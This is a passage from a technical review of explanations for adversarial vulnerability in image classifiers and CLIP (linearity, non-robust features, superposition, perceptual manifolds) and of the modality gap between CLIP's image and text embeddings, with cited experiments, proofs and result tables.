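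*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) had already found that networks are much less linear in the direction of a one-step gradient attack than in a random direction, and concluded that this refutes the main assumption of the linear explanation. Salvatore and colleagues add that the linear explanation does not easily explain why many small steps work so much better than one large one. Many small, coordinated pixel changes can still add up to a large effect, provided that the attacker keeps correcting their signs along the way.

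*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) offers an alternative explanation that does not depend on linearity. It proposes that the boundary between two classes can tilt until it runs close to the data, in directions along which natural images hardly vary. Training does not penalize this tilt, because almost no training images lie on the wrong side of the boundary.

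Chung and Kim (2026) argue in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* that contrastive training has a similar gap, because the usual losses shape how embeddings are distributed but do not directly limit how an embedding responds to changes in the image's pixels. They also estimated, from a limited set of probe directions, how many independent directions an embedding moves in when the input changes slightly. The three CLIP models scored between 18.7 and 21.7, within the range of 14.1 to 29.9 for all 26 encoders. CLIP's sensitivity is therefore concentrated in few directions, but no more so than that of encoders trained quite differently. Chung and Kim wanted to predict whether encoders can tell which shape is where in a picture, and they did not run attacks.

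If a short linear range caused the weakness, networks that resist attacks should have a longer one, but they mainly respond less to small changes and are not much more linear. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports that robust training reduced a network's departure from linearity by about two orders of magnitude. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that ResNet-50 networks trained to resist Euclidean perturbations had almost the same linear range as an ordinary one, 0.20 to 0.23 gray levels, and that training with maximum-change budgets of up to 4/255 roughly doubled it. The results probably differ because Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the error in absolute terms, while Szymkowiak and colleagues measured it relative to the predicted movement. In the Euclidean case, the average squared movement that the Jacobian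 predicts fell by a factor of about 1,700, which would shrink the absolute error even if the relative error stayed the same.

### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the images. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the right answer.
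2. Images contain patterns that predict the answer well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues call them non-robust features.
3. People do not notice these patterns.

An ordinary network will therefore learn to depend on non-robust features. An attacker can replace those of one class with those of another, which changes the network's answer while the picture looks the same to a person. On this view, the network has learned real patterns in the data that people do not use.

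In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures with apparently wrong labels. For example, they perturbed a picture of a dog until a classifier took it for a cat, then labelled it "cat". When they chose the target labels at random, a person could see nothing in a picture that hinted at its label. Yet a new network trained entirely on such pictures learned to classify ordinary, unaltered images. The perturbations must have contained information that holds for real cats. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes a companion test, in which Ilyas and colleagues made one dataset that kept only robust features and another that kept only non-robust ones. Networks trained normally on either dataset learned to classify ordinary images, but only those trained on the robust one gained some resistance to attacks.

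The argument extends to CLIP because its loss rewards any pattern that helps match a picture with its caption, whether or not a person can see it. The argument is also consistent with Fort's finding that perturbations still worked when the labels were reworded, as they should if they add patterns that really go with the target concept. However, any perturbation that moves the embedding into the target's neighbourhood would also still work after rewording, so the finding does not single out this explanation.

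Researchers dispute how useful the hidden patterns are. The original experiment used supervised classifiers both to make the relabelled pictures and to learn from them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features are as useful as natural ones, an encoder should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. It concludes that they fail this harder test. For CLIP, this test matters more than the original experiment, because CLIP's embedding has to serve many tasks, not just one list of labels.

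Some adversarial examples may not involve such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. A new network would learn nothing about real images from a perturbation of this kind. The relabelling experiment shows that at least some perturbations carry real information, but it cannot show that all of them do.

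Sohl-Dickstein (2023) reported in a short talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, that perturbations designed for image models also affect human perception. If so, people may be weakly sensitive to some of the same patterns, and would differ from networks only in degree.

Salvatore and colleagues object that the explanation is incomplete. In their measurements, robust networks ignore certain patterns, but the whole set of images that such a network accepts as one class is also less spread out. The strength of this objection depends on whether their way of measuring that set is sound.

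### Concepts that share directions

A newer explanation is superposition. Many researchers think that a network represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in its internal space, and that the length of the vector along that direction shows how strongly the feature is present. In superposition, the network stores more features than the space has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, and activating one feature slightly activates others. The embedding of CLIP ViT-B/16 has 512 dimensions, and the model can recognise far more than 512 kinds of thing.

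Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the effect as follows. Let $h$ be the internal vector, $v_i$ the direction of feature $i$, and $a_i$ the strength with which it is active. With directions of length 1, the network reads feature $j$ as

$$v_j^{\top}h = a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,\big(v_j^{\top}v_i\big)$$

The first term is the feature's true strength, and the sum is interference from the other features. A natural image activates few features at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many features together and choose their signs so that their contributions add up.

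Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 unrelated features each overlap with "truck" by 0.05, some positively and some negatively. An ordinary picture strongly activates ten of them, and their overlaps partly cancel, leaving a false reading for "truck" of about 0.16. An attacker who changes all 200 by only 0.1, each in the direction that raises the "truck" reading, produces a false reading of 1.0, the same as a real truck. This resembles the linear explanation, but the sum is now over features inside the network. It could also explain why perturbations look like noise, because most of the features they activate are unrelated to the target.

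Small artificial networks allow a direct test because researchers can control how much superposition occurs. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. The less often each feature appeared in the data, the more features the network packed in, and the more vulnerable it became. The trend had one dip, where the network arranged its features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. In the reverse test, training the same networks on perturbed inputs reduced superposition and roughly halved the average interference.

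Stevinson and colleagues built a simple classifier for which they could calculate the best attack from the arrangement of the class directions. Projected gradient descent found almost the same perturbations, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. At least in this setting, removing superposition removed adversarial examples. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it arranged the directions at right angles, and all 1,000 attacks failed. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

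Real networks are harder to test, since nobody knows the full list of features or can switch superposition off. Stevinson and colleagues forced superposition on Vision Transformer classifiers by inserting a narrow layer before the output, then tested whether the overlaps between class directions predicted which other classes an attack would disturb. For instance, an attack that made a classifier label a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and 0.16 when it had ten. Stronger weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, had a similar effect without a narrow layer. It reduced the number of dimensions that the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

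The low correlation in the wide networks limits the scope of this explanation. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary, and that it may be a secondary cause in networks with spare capacity.

Gorton and Lewis tested ResNet18 with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to break an internal vector down into a few active features. The autoencoders reconstructed the vectors of robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but robust networks may also carry less fine detail, which would make their vectors easier to reconstruct. In the last layer, images attacked with projected gradient descent activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, as the superposition explanation predicts. A weaker one-step attack hardly changed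 the number of active features.

Superposition could connect the earlier explanations. Stevinson and colleagues argue that near-linear behaviour lets an attacker follow gradients, while the overlaps between features determine which directions are sensitive. The same pattern in an image could be robust or fragile depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that decide the answer. Neither team tested CLIP, but a similar experiment looks feasible because the text embeddings of the labels would replace the class directions in zero-shot classification, and their overlaps are easy to calculate.

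### A concept that fills the space of images

Other researchers study the space of all possible images. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz et al., 2018) proves a bound, for a simple artificial dataset, that links a classifier's error rate to the average distance from a point to the nearest misclassified point. In many dimensions, even rare mistakes can lie close to almost every correctly classified input.

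Salvatore and colleagues, whose work appeared in March 2026, shift attention from the space to the network. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a concept as the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to it:

$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>p_0\}$$

One argument for why a small change is enough concerns the set of images that a network confidently matches to a concept. Each image is a point $x$ in a space of $D$ dimensions, where $D$ is the number of pixel values. For a classifier, the set contains every $x$ to which the network gives class $c$ with probability $p(c\mid x)$ of at least $p_0$, usually 0.9. For CLIP, it contains every image whose embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to the embedding of a text. The argument is that this set has vastly more dimensions than the set of natural images of the concept, and that volume typically grows exponentially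 with dimension. The set therefore fills so much of the space that every image lies close to it, and an attacker can reach it with a small change in pixels.

To sample the set, they begin with an image of random noise and follow the gradient until it crosses the threshold. They repeat this many times and calculate the participation ratio of the resulting images,

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

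where each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along one of $D$ perpendicular directions. If the samples spread equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is $k$.

| Network and concept | Pixel values | Natural images | Perceptual manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", 32 by 32 input | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, scenes such as a bedroom | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |
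| CLIP ViT-B/32, a string of nonsense letters | 150,528 | none exist | about the same |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |

A second estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 3,450 dimensions for the CLIP scenes and about 45 for natural photographs. The CLIP samples look like noise regardless of the text.

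Salvatore and colleagues connect dimension with distance through a simplified model. They replace the perceptual manifold with an ellipsoid of $d$ dimensions, placed at random in a space of $D$ dimensions, and estimate the squared distance from a random image to it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{distance}^2\big]\approx\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\;\sqrt{d/6}-R_{\text{eff}}\Big\}^2$$

$R_{\text{eff}}$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The difference between two random pixel values has variance 1/6, so each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the squared distance. The other term is the squared distance that remains if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the point along the dimensions it does have. For 32 by 32 images, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one of full dimension.

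Even a squared distance of 50 is much larger than the change an attack makes. Changing every value of such an image by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only about 3. The model explains why the distance shrinks, but not why it becomes as small as real attacks require. Salvatore and colleagues rely on measurements for that.

Among 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, with robust accuracies ranging from 0% to more than 70%, those with higher robust accuracy had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension. The squared distance from a noise image to the manifold was about 600 for the manifolds of lowest dimension and approached zero for those of highest dimension. A smaller set of ImageNet classifiers showed the same trends. In the most robust classifiers, a few samples from the manifolds of lowest dimension looked like a horse, a dog or a deer.

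#### Does the sampler measure the concept or the noise?

The largest dimension estimates may reflect the random noise in the starting images. Random noise varies equally in every direction, so if the sampler changes it only slightly, the results will have nearly the full dimension whatever the concept. A million images of pure noise, the largest sample that Salvatore and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, and they report about 3,060 for an ordinary classifier. They also included the nonsense text to check whether dimension depends on meaning, and it does not. The measured dimension may therefore depend more on the encoder and the sampler than on any concept.

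In their results, the same sampler, starting from the same kind of noise, finds only about 250 dimensions for the most robust classifiers, so the noise alone does not determine the estimate. When they started from natural images instead, the distances to the manifold were slightly shorter and closely tracked those from noise. This supports the claim that an ordinary network's manifold lies near any input. It gives less support to the dimension estimates, because the sampler leaves most of the starting noise in place unless it moves far enough to replace it. Dimension and distance are therefore not independent findings, and the participation ratio may largely reflect how far the sampler had to move.

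The comparison with natural images is also uneven, because it sets everything that a network accepts against only the photographs that people happened to take. People would still recognise a cat under faint noise in any of the 150,528 directions, so the set of all images that a person accepts as a cat also extends in every direction. A high participation ratio also does not imply a large volume. A set of two points on each axis, all equally far from the centre, has the highest possible ratio but zero volume. There is much better evidence that an ordinary network's manifold is close to most images than that it fills most of the space.

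#### Thresholds that differ in severity

The threshold of 0.6 for CLIP is about twice what a natural image typically scores against a general description, so the perceptual manifold for "a photo of a cat" contains hardly any photographs of cats. Salvatore and colleagues chose a strict threshold because white noise scores almost as high as natural images. A lower threshold could only add images to the manifold, so the strict one does not exaggerate its size, but the added images could raise or lower the participation ratio. Attacks can exceed 0.6, as they did on ImageBind, but zero-shot classification requires a much lower score.

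The fixed threshold of 0.9 is harder to defend for the 18 classifiers. Ordinary classifiers are often at least 95% confident on test images they label correctly, while robust ones are often only 60% to 70% confident. The threshold therefore selects images that are typical for ordinary classifiers but exceptional for robust ones. This difference alone could explain some of the fall in dimension.

#### Correlation across networks that are not CLIP

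None of the 18 classifiers is a contrastive encoder. CLIP's figures match those of the least robust among them, which is consistent with the trend but adds only one data point. Measuring robustly trained versions of CLIP would be a better test, but Salvatore and colleagues did not include any.

The link between manifold dimension and vulnerability to attack can be loose. One classifier had a robust accuracy of 43%, even though its perceptual manifolds had participation ratios from 1,397 to 3,016 out of 3,072. If nearly full dimension were enough to put every class within reach of an attack, its robust accuracy should have been close to zero.

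The trend has other possible causes. Robust training makes a network less sensitive to small changes, and Gorton and Lewis's experiments suggest that it also reduces interference between features. Either effect would make it harder to turn noise into an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat, which would lower the participation ratio. Salvatore and colleagues point out that nobody had trained the 18 classifiers to have lower-dimensional manifolds, so the trend was a genuine prediction. They describe lower dimension as a likely precondition for robustness. To show that it is a cause, someone would have to reduce the dimension directly, without training on attacked images, and find that attacks became harder.

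## How image and text embeddings are arranged in the shared space

CLIP places image and text embeddings in separate regions of the sphere. This modality gap is so wide that two unrelated photographs usually have more similar embeddings than a photograph and its own caption. Researchers largely agree on this description, but disagree about what causes the gap and whether closing it would make the encoder more accurate.

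### The arrangement that the loss should favour

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, describe a good arrangement with two quantities. The first is the closeness of matched pairs. If $f$ is the encoder and $x$ and $y$ are a matched pair, it is the average

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\ \text{matched}}\;\|f(x)-f(y)\|^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha>0$$

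With $\alpha=2$, pairs that coincide score 0 and pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.3 score 1.4.

The second quantity is uniformity, which measures how evenly the embeddings spread over the sphere. Here $x$ and $y$ are two independent random inputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}=\log\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|^{2}},\qquad t>0$$

With the common choice of $t=2$, the value is 0 if all embeddings coincide. It is close to −4 if they spread evenly in many dimensions, because two random directions are then almost at right angles. The average dot product would be a worse measure because two clumps on opposite sides of the sphere would get the same score as an even spread. Wang and Isola proved that only the even spread minimises their formula.

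They also proved that the contrastive loss favours both properties. As the number $M$ of wrong partners for each item grows, the loss minus $\log M$ approaches

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\ \text{matched}}\big[f(x)^{\top}f(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,e^{f(x')^{\top}f(x)/\tau}\Big]$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. The first term is lowest when matched pairs coincide, and the second when the embeddings spread evenly.

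The proof assumes that one encoder handles both members of each pair, for instance two crops of the same photograph. CLIP has two encoders, and its version of the second term compares images only with texts. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) point out in *It's Not a Modality Gap* that CLIP's loss does not directly push images away from other images or texts away from other texts. They fine-tuned a 128-dimensional version of CLIP with its usual loss and measured a uniformity of −2.02. Adding uniformity and closeness terms to the loss lowered this to about −3.7, so the usual loss had left much of the sphere empty.

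### Two cones with a gap between them

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) encoded 5,000 captioned photographs from the MS-COCO dataset and measured the cosine similarity between embeddings from the same encoder. The average was 0.47 for CLIP's image encoder and 0.51 for its text encoder, whereas evenly spread embeddings would average about 0. They call this the cone effect, because all the embeddings point in roughly the same direction. The cone is narrow only by the standards of high-dimensional space. An average similarity of 0.47 means that a typical image embedding is about 47 degrees from the cone's centre, but in 512 dimensions almost all directions are close to 90 degrees from any given one.

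The cones exist before training. In a ResNet with random weights, pairs of embeddings had an average similarity of 0.99, and the effect appeared even with pure noise as input. Liang and colleagues attribute it to the network's nonlinear steps, because random networks without them showed little of it. They proved that a wide random layer followed by ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, will very probably make two inputs more similar unless they are already very close. Each further layer adds to the effect. The direction of the cone depends on the random weights, so an image encoder and a text encoder start with cones that point in different directions.

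Image and text embeddings are still apart after training. In CLIP, the gap vector, which joins the centres of the two sets, has a length of 0.82. Liang and colleagues found similar gaps in models of videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences. Two random photographs have an average similarity of 0.47 in CLIP, while a photograph and a text describing it typically have a similarity of about 0.3.

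Most of the separation between image and text embeddings is in a few coordinates. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, compared the average value of each coordinate for images and for texts. Most averages were similar, but a few were very different, and two coordinates were enough to tell every image from every text. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found nine coordinates in CLIP ViT-B/32 that indicate whether an embedding came from an image or a text. Two of them separated the MS-COCO images from the captions perfectly.

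Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, looked at directions instead of single coordinates. They pooled image and text embeddings and found the direction in which the combined set varies most. Across 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, this direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text centres. The gap between any two centres lies along a single direction, but this gap lies almost entirely along the direction of greatest variation, so the embeddings differ most by whether the input was an image or a text.

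The sets of image and text embeddings also differ in shape. When Sharma and Saxena moved the centres of both sets to the same point, the distributions still differed in 21 of the 23 cases.

### Off-centre ellipsoids

Levi and Gilboa studied CLIP's embeddings before normalisation, when they still have different lengths. The image embeddings and the text embeddings each lie in a thin shell around their own centre. The image embeddings are on average 7.6 from their centre, with a standard deviation of only about 0.44, and none lie near it. High-dimensional data often form such shells. CLIP's shells are ellipsoids because some coordinates vary much more than others, and they are tilted because the coordinates are correlated. Their centres are far from the origin, at a distance of 0.94 times the shell's radius for images and 1.03 times for texts.

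The offset and the cone effect are the same fact measured in two ways. If a shell of radius $r$ has its centre at distance $m$ from the origin, the average cosine similarity of two random members is about

$$\frac{m^{2}}{m^{2}+r^{2}}$$

Levi and Gilboa's ratios give 0.47 for images and 0.51 for texts, which are the averages that Liang and colleagues measured.

Levi and Gilboa argue that the offset helps CLIP deal with false negatives, which are pairs treated as mismatched by the loss even though the text fits the image. A batch may contain several photographs of people playing tennis, and each caption may describe all of them. The loss penalises high confidence in such cases. Embeddings near the centre of their set have similar scores with many others, so placing common scenes there makes the encoder less confident about them. Unusual scenes can then be placed further out, where the encoder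 can be more confident. Levi and Gilboa measure how typical an item is by its conformity, the average cosine similarity to all other items of its kind. Conformity had a correlation of 0.9998 with similarity to the mean embedding. They also suggest that the modality gap exists because it makes the conformity of images and of texts follow matching distributions.

One test moved all the image embeddings together, towards or away from the origin, and recalculated the loss on 5,000 MS-COCO pairs. Moving them towards the origin lowered the loss for pairs that CLIP matched correctly and raised it for the others. The total loss was lowest near the embeddings' actual position. The offset therefore suits CLIP as trained, but the test did not change the model's weights, so it cannot show that an encoder trained into a different arrangement would do worse.

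### Does the gap come from the starting weights or from the loss?

Liang and colleagues argue that the gap between image and text embeddings begins at random initialization, when the two encoders place their outputs in separate cones, and that the contrastive loss preserves it. They moved CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other along the gap vector and recalculated the loss. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss.

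Their next experiment weakened the first half of this account. They rotated the text embeddings to overlap with the image embeddings, then trained a small CLIP model from scratch, and a gap still opened. Fahim and colleagues removed more of the suspected causes by replacing the text encoder with a second image encoder, making the two sets of embeddings overlap at the start, and using pairs of identical images. Mager and colleagues went further by giving two image encoders identical starting weights and training them to match two rotated, cropped and noisy views of the same handwritten digit.

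| Experiment | Centre distance before training | Centre distance after training | Accuracy of a linear classifier that tells the two sets apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, ordinary start | 1.19 | 1.30 | not given |
| Liang and colleagues, overlapping start | 0.04 | 0.75 | not given |
| Fahim and colleagues, identical images | 0.00 | 0.06 | 100% |
| Mager and colleagues, temperature 0.01 | sets overlap | 0.75 | 100% |
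| Mager and colleagues, temperature above 0.09 | sets overlap | about 0.07 | about 50% |

A gap can therefore arise without a difference between images and texts, and without initial separation. The starting weights still affect its size, since embeddings that overlapped at the start of Liang and colleagues' experiment ended up with a gap only 57% as large. These training runs were small, with far fewer pairs than CLIP's 400 million.

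The third row also shows why the choice of measure matters. Fahim and colleagues conclude that the loss creates a gap even under ideal conditions, because a linear classifier could separate the two sets perfectly. But the centres had moved only 0.06 apart, which is almost no gap compared with CLIP's 0.82. In 512 dimensions, a small but consistent difference is enough for perfect separation.

The gap between image and text embeddings may also depend on the number of dimensions. In a three-dimensional version of CLIP, the two sets first formed separate clusters, then merged and spread over the sphere. After Fahim and colleagues fine-tuned larger versions with the usual loss, the centres of the two sets were 0.10 apart in 32 dimensions, 0.31 in 64 and 0.66 in 128.

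### Uncertain matches at a low temperature

Mager and colleagues explain the role of temperature with an approximation. With $a_{ij}$ again standing for the similarity between image $i$ and text $j$, and $a_{ii}$ for that of the correct pair, the loss for image $i$ at a very low temperature is roughly

$$\mathcal{L}_i\approx\frac{\max_j a_{ij}-a_{ii}}{\tau}$$

At very low temperatures, the contrastive loss for an image is approximately zero if the correct text has the highest similarity. If another text scores higher, the loss is approximately the difference between the two scores divided by the temperature, so even a small difference produces a large loss. An encoder that cannot avoid some mistakes can still reduce their loss by making all the similarities closer to each other. The texts are then all at similar distances from the image, and none is very close to it. At higher temperatures,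 correct matches need larger differences in similarity to get a low loss, so spreading the embeddings out reduces the loss more.

The argument depends on unavoidable mistakes, and the experiments fit this well. When Fahim and colleagues used identical images as pairs, the loss fell to zero and the centres hardly separated. Mager and colleagues used heavily altered digits, which are easy to confuse with other digits of the same class, and their encoders moved far apart. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with six image-text pairs on a sphere, two of them mismatched. At low temperature, the loss kept the image and text embeddings apart, but not after they removed the mismatch. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) summarises an analysis of training dynamics that also identifies mismatched pairs and a learnable temperature as key causes.

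Schrodi and colleagues concluded that the gap between image and text embeddings comes mainly from an information imbalance in the data. A caption mentions only some of what its photograph shows, and the encoder cannot determine from the image which parts those will be. This limits how close the embeddings of a matched pair can get. The encoder compensates by making all images and texts less similar to each other, which opens the gap. The researchers tested this explanation by varying how many attributes, such as colour and thickness, the captions of synthetic digit images mentioned, and by altering captions in a large collection of real photographs.

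In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) object to Schrodi and colleagues' explanation with a small counterexample. If a dataset consists of two images that share one caption, training pulls all three embeddings to the same point and no gap remains. This doesn't settle the question, because Schrodi and colleagues' explanation depends on a trade-off between moving an image closer to its own caption and keeping it away from others, and the example has no other captions. Mager and colleagues' digit experiment is a stronger objection, because a gap appeared even though neither encoder received richer inputs than the other.

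These cases all involve uncertainty about which pairs match, whether from sparse captions, wrong captions, false negatives or noisy views. Schrodi and colleagues themselves describe the gap as a by-product of how the model handles uncertainty. Together, the experiments support the view that the loss opens a gap when two separate encoders are trained on uncertain matches at a low temperature. Information imbalance would then be one common source of uncertainty, probably an important one for CLIP, but not a necessary one.

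Mager and colleagues' remedy, xNCE, swaps the image and text of each pair in part of each batch, so an image's wrong partners include other images as well as texts. A gap between image and text embeddings then raises the loss, because unrelated images would be more similar to the image than its own caption is. On the digits at a temperature of 0.01, xNCE reduced the distance between centres from 0.75 to 0.09.

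### A proof that an existing gap persists

Chowers and colleagues analyse what the loss does to image and text embeddings that are already apart. Their first theorem (3.1) assumes that each set is a tight cluster and that the distance between the clusters is much larger than their width. The loss pulls each text towards its own image and pushes it away from the other images. Texts on the side nearer the images move away from them because the push is slightly stronger than the pull, while texts on the far side move closer because the pull is stronger. As a result, each cluster becomes flat in the direction of the gap.

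The second theorem (3.2) starts from that flat state. It also assumes that each text receives a total matching probability of 1 from all the images, and each image receives the same from all the texts. The push and pull along the gap then cancel, so further training cannot close it. In every other direction, matched pairs move closer until they coincide. The final difference between an image and its text is the same vector for every pair, and it is at right angles to the difference between any two images or any two texts.

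The assumption about balanced probabilities is essential. Chowers and colleagues ran a simulation in which both clusters started out flat but the probabilities did not balance. The points spread out along the gap again, and the gap closed. They conclude that confining embeddings to a few dimensions is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) instead assumes that images and texts must each stay within their own hyperplane, a flat slice through the space, and proves that the gap then converges to the smallest angle between the two hyperplanes. The simulation does not contradict this, because its points could leave the flat region where they started.

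The theorems are compatible with Mager and colleagues' experiment, in which the embeddings overlapped at the start. The theorems give conditions under which a gap persists, but they don't rule out a gap arising in other ways. Mager and colleagues' encoders start outside those conditions, so the theorems don't apply to them. However, the experiment contradicts Chowers and colleagues' broader conclusion that the gap results from the loss acting on encoders that start apart.

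One mechanism may also lead to the other. In Mager and colleagues' experiment, the encoders' embeddings separated almost immediately, and the low temperature kept their similarities within a narrow range. The embeddings may then have resembled the tight, distant clusters of the first theorem. If so, the gap should end up nearly the same for every pair and at right angles to both sets of embeddings, which would be easy to check.

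Trained encoders only partly reach the final state of the second theorem. In the encoders that Chowers and colleagues measured, the gap vector is nearly perpendicular to both sets. But images and texts are arranged differently within their sets, so the difference between an image and its text cannot be the same for every pair. Schrodi and colleagues ranked each class's nearest neighbours among the image embeddings and again among the text embeddings. On four of five datasets, CLIP's two rankings disagreed about the order of roughly half of all pairs of neighbours, as two random rankings would.

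In practice, Liang and colleagues greatly reduced or closed CLIP's gap by fine-tuning the model at temperatures of 0.1 and 1. The theorems treat embeddings as points that move independently, but changing a real encoder's weights moves many embeddings at once.

### Does closing the gap improve accuracy?

Schrodi and colleagues measured the gap between image and text embeddings in 98 encoders, both as the distance between the centres of the two sets and as the distance between matched pairs relative to distances within each set. When they controlled for factors such as encoder size and training data, smaller gaps went with better accuracy. Without these controls, encoders with larger gaps tended to be slightly more accurate, which is misleading because those factors also tended to vary with the gap.

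Moving a trained encoder's embeddings has small and inconsistent effects on accuracy. Liang and colleagues varied the gap between image and text embeddings on five tasks, and the best gap size for each task improved accuracy by 0.1 to 2.4 percentage points. Accuracy was highest with a wider gap on some tasks and a narrower gap on others.

Chowers and colleagues proved that moving every label embedding by the same vector preserves the order of the labels' similarities to a given image if the vector is at right angles to all the differences between label embeddings. Such a move changes all the similarities equally. The gap vector is only nearly at right angles to these differences, so the researchers first removed the part that was not. When they then closed the gap, accuracy stayed the same and the labels were less sensitive to noise.

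Sharma and Saxena show what happens when that part remains. Let $v$ be the gap direction, $x$ an image embedding, $t_c$ the embedding of label $c$, and $\bar\beta$ the average position of images along $v$. Subtracting this average from the image changes its score for label $c$ to

$$(x-\bar\beta v)^{\top}t_c = x^{\top}t_c-\bar\beta\,(v^{\top}t_c)$$

The last term differs between labels unless they all have the same position along $v$, so the shift favours some labels over others regardless of what the image shows. It changed 27% of predictions and reduced average accuracy from 60.7% to 58.7%. The net loss was small because 7.8% of images went from right to wrong while 5.8% went from wrong to right.

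They compared four operations that researchers have said remove the gap, using three ways of reading the embeddings. Ordinary search ranks only images for a text query and only texts for an image query. Mixed search ranks images and texts together in one list. The table gives the change from the original embeddings. Recall is the average share of queries whose match appears in the first one, five or ten results. The mixed-search score runs from 0 to 1.

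| Operation | Classification accuracy (points) | Ordinary search, recall (points) | Mixed search, ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each set's average position along the gap | −2.1 | −6.9 | +0.132 |
| Delete each embedding's position along the gap | −2.1 | −7.1 | +0.135 |
| Delete it, then restore length 1 | −9.1 | −14.3 | +0.122 |
| Subtract each set's whole centre, then restore length 1 | +2.5 | −1.4 | +0.169 |

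Deleting the gap direction improves mixed search, where the candidates include both images and texts, every time because the original embeddings fail at it almost completely. In Sharma and Saxena's main test, the correct match was always of the other kind, a text for an image query or an image for a text query. The original embeddings ranked nearly everything of the query's own kind first and scored 0.0002. Deleting the gap direction raised the score to 0.216, while deleting random directions had no effect. Ordinary search does not have this problem because all candidates are of one kind. There, rescaling the embeddings to length 1 after the deletion lowers recall, because it enlarges some candidates' scores more than others. Correcting for this recovered 95% of the lost recall on average, but the correction did not work reliably on other encoders.

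Training can also reduce the gap, and the method matters more than the size of the remaining gap. Fahim and colleagues added terms for uniformity and closeness to CLIP's loss. In 128 dimensions, the distance between the centres of the image and text embeddings fell from 0.66 to between 0.08 and 0.14. Search performance stayed about the same or fell slightly, and average zero-shot accuracy rose. But the models were weak, with only 13% to 15% accuracy on ImageNet, because they had replaced CLIP's final layer with a smaller, randomly initialised one.

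Mager and colleagues tried the same kind of loss on CLIP ViT-B/16 with its final layer intact. They fine-tuned each version on MS-COCO. The search column gives the share of images for which the correct caption ranked first.

| Fine-tuning method | Centre distance | Search accuracy | Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss, temperature starting at 0.01 | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
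| Usual loss, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| Fahim and colleagues' added terms | 0.12–0.15 | 76.3% | 43.6% |
| xNCE, 1% of pairs swapped | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| xNCE, 50% of pairs swapped | 0.05 | 75.2% | 46.3% |

The third and fourth methods left gaps of similar size, but their ImageNet accuracy differed by more than ten percentage points. xNCE improved only slightly on the usual loss, and some of that gain may come from its temperature, which started at 0.02. The method that almost eliminated the gap hurt performance by far the most, because it lacked the low temperature that helps CLIP distinguish similar things.

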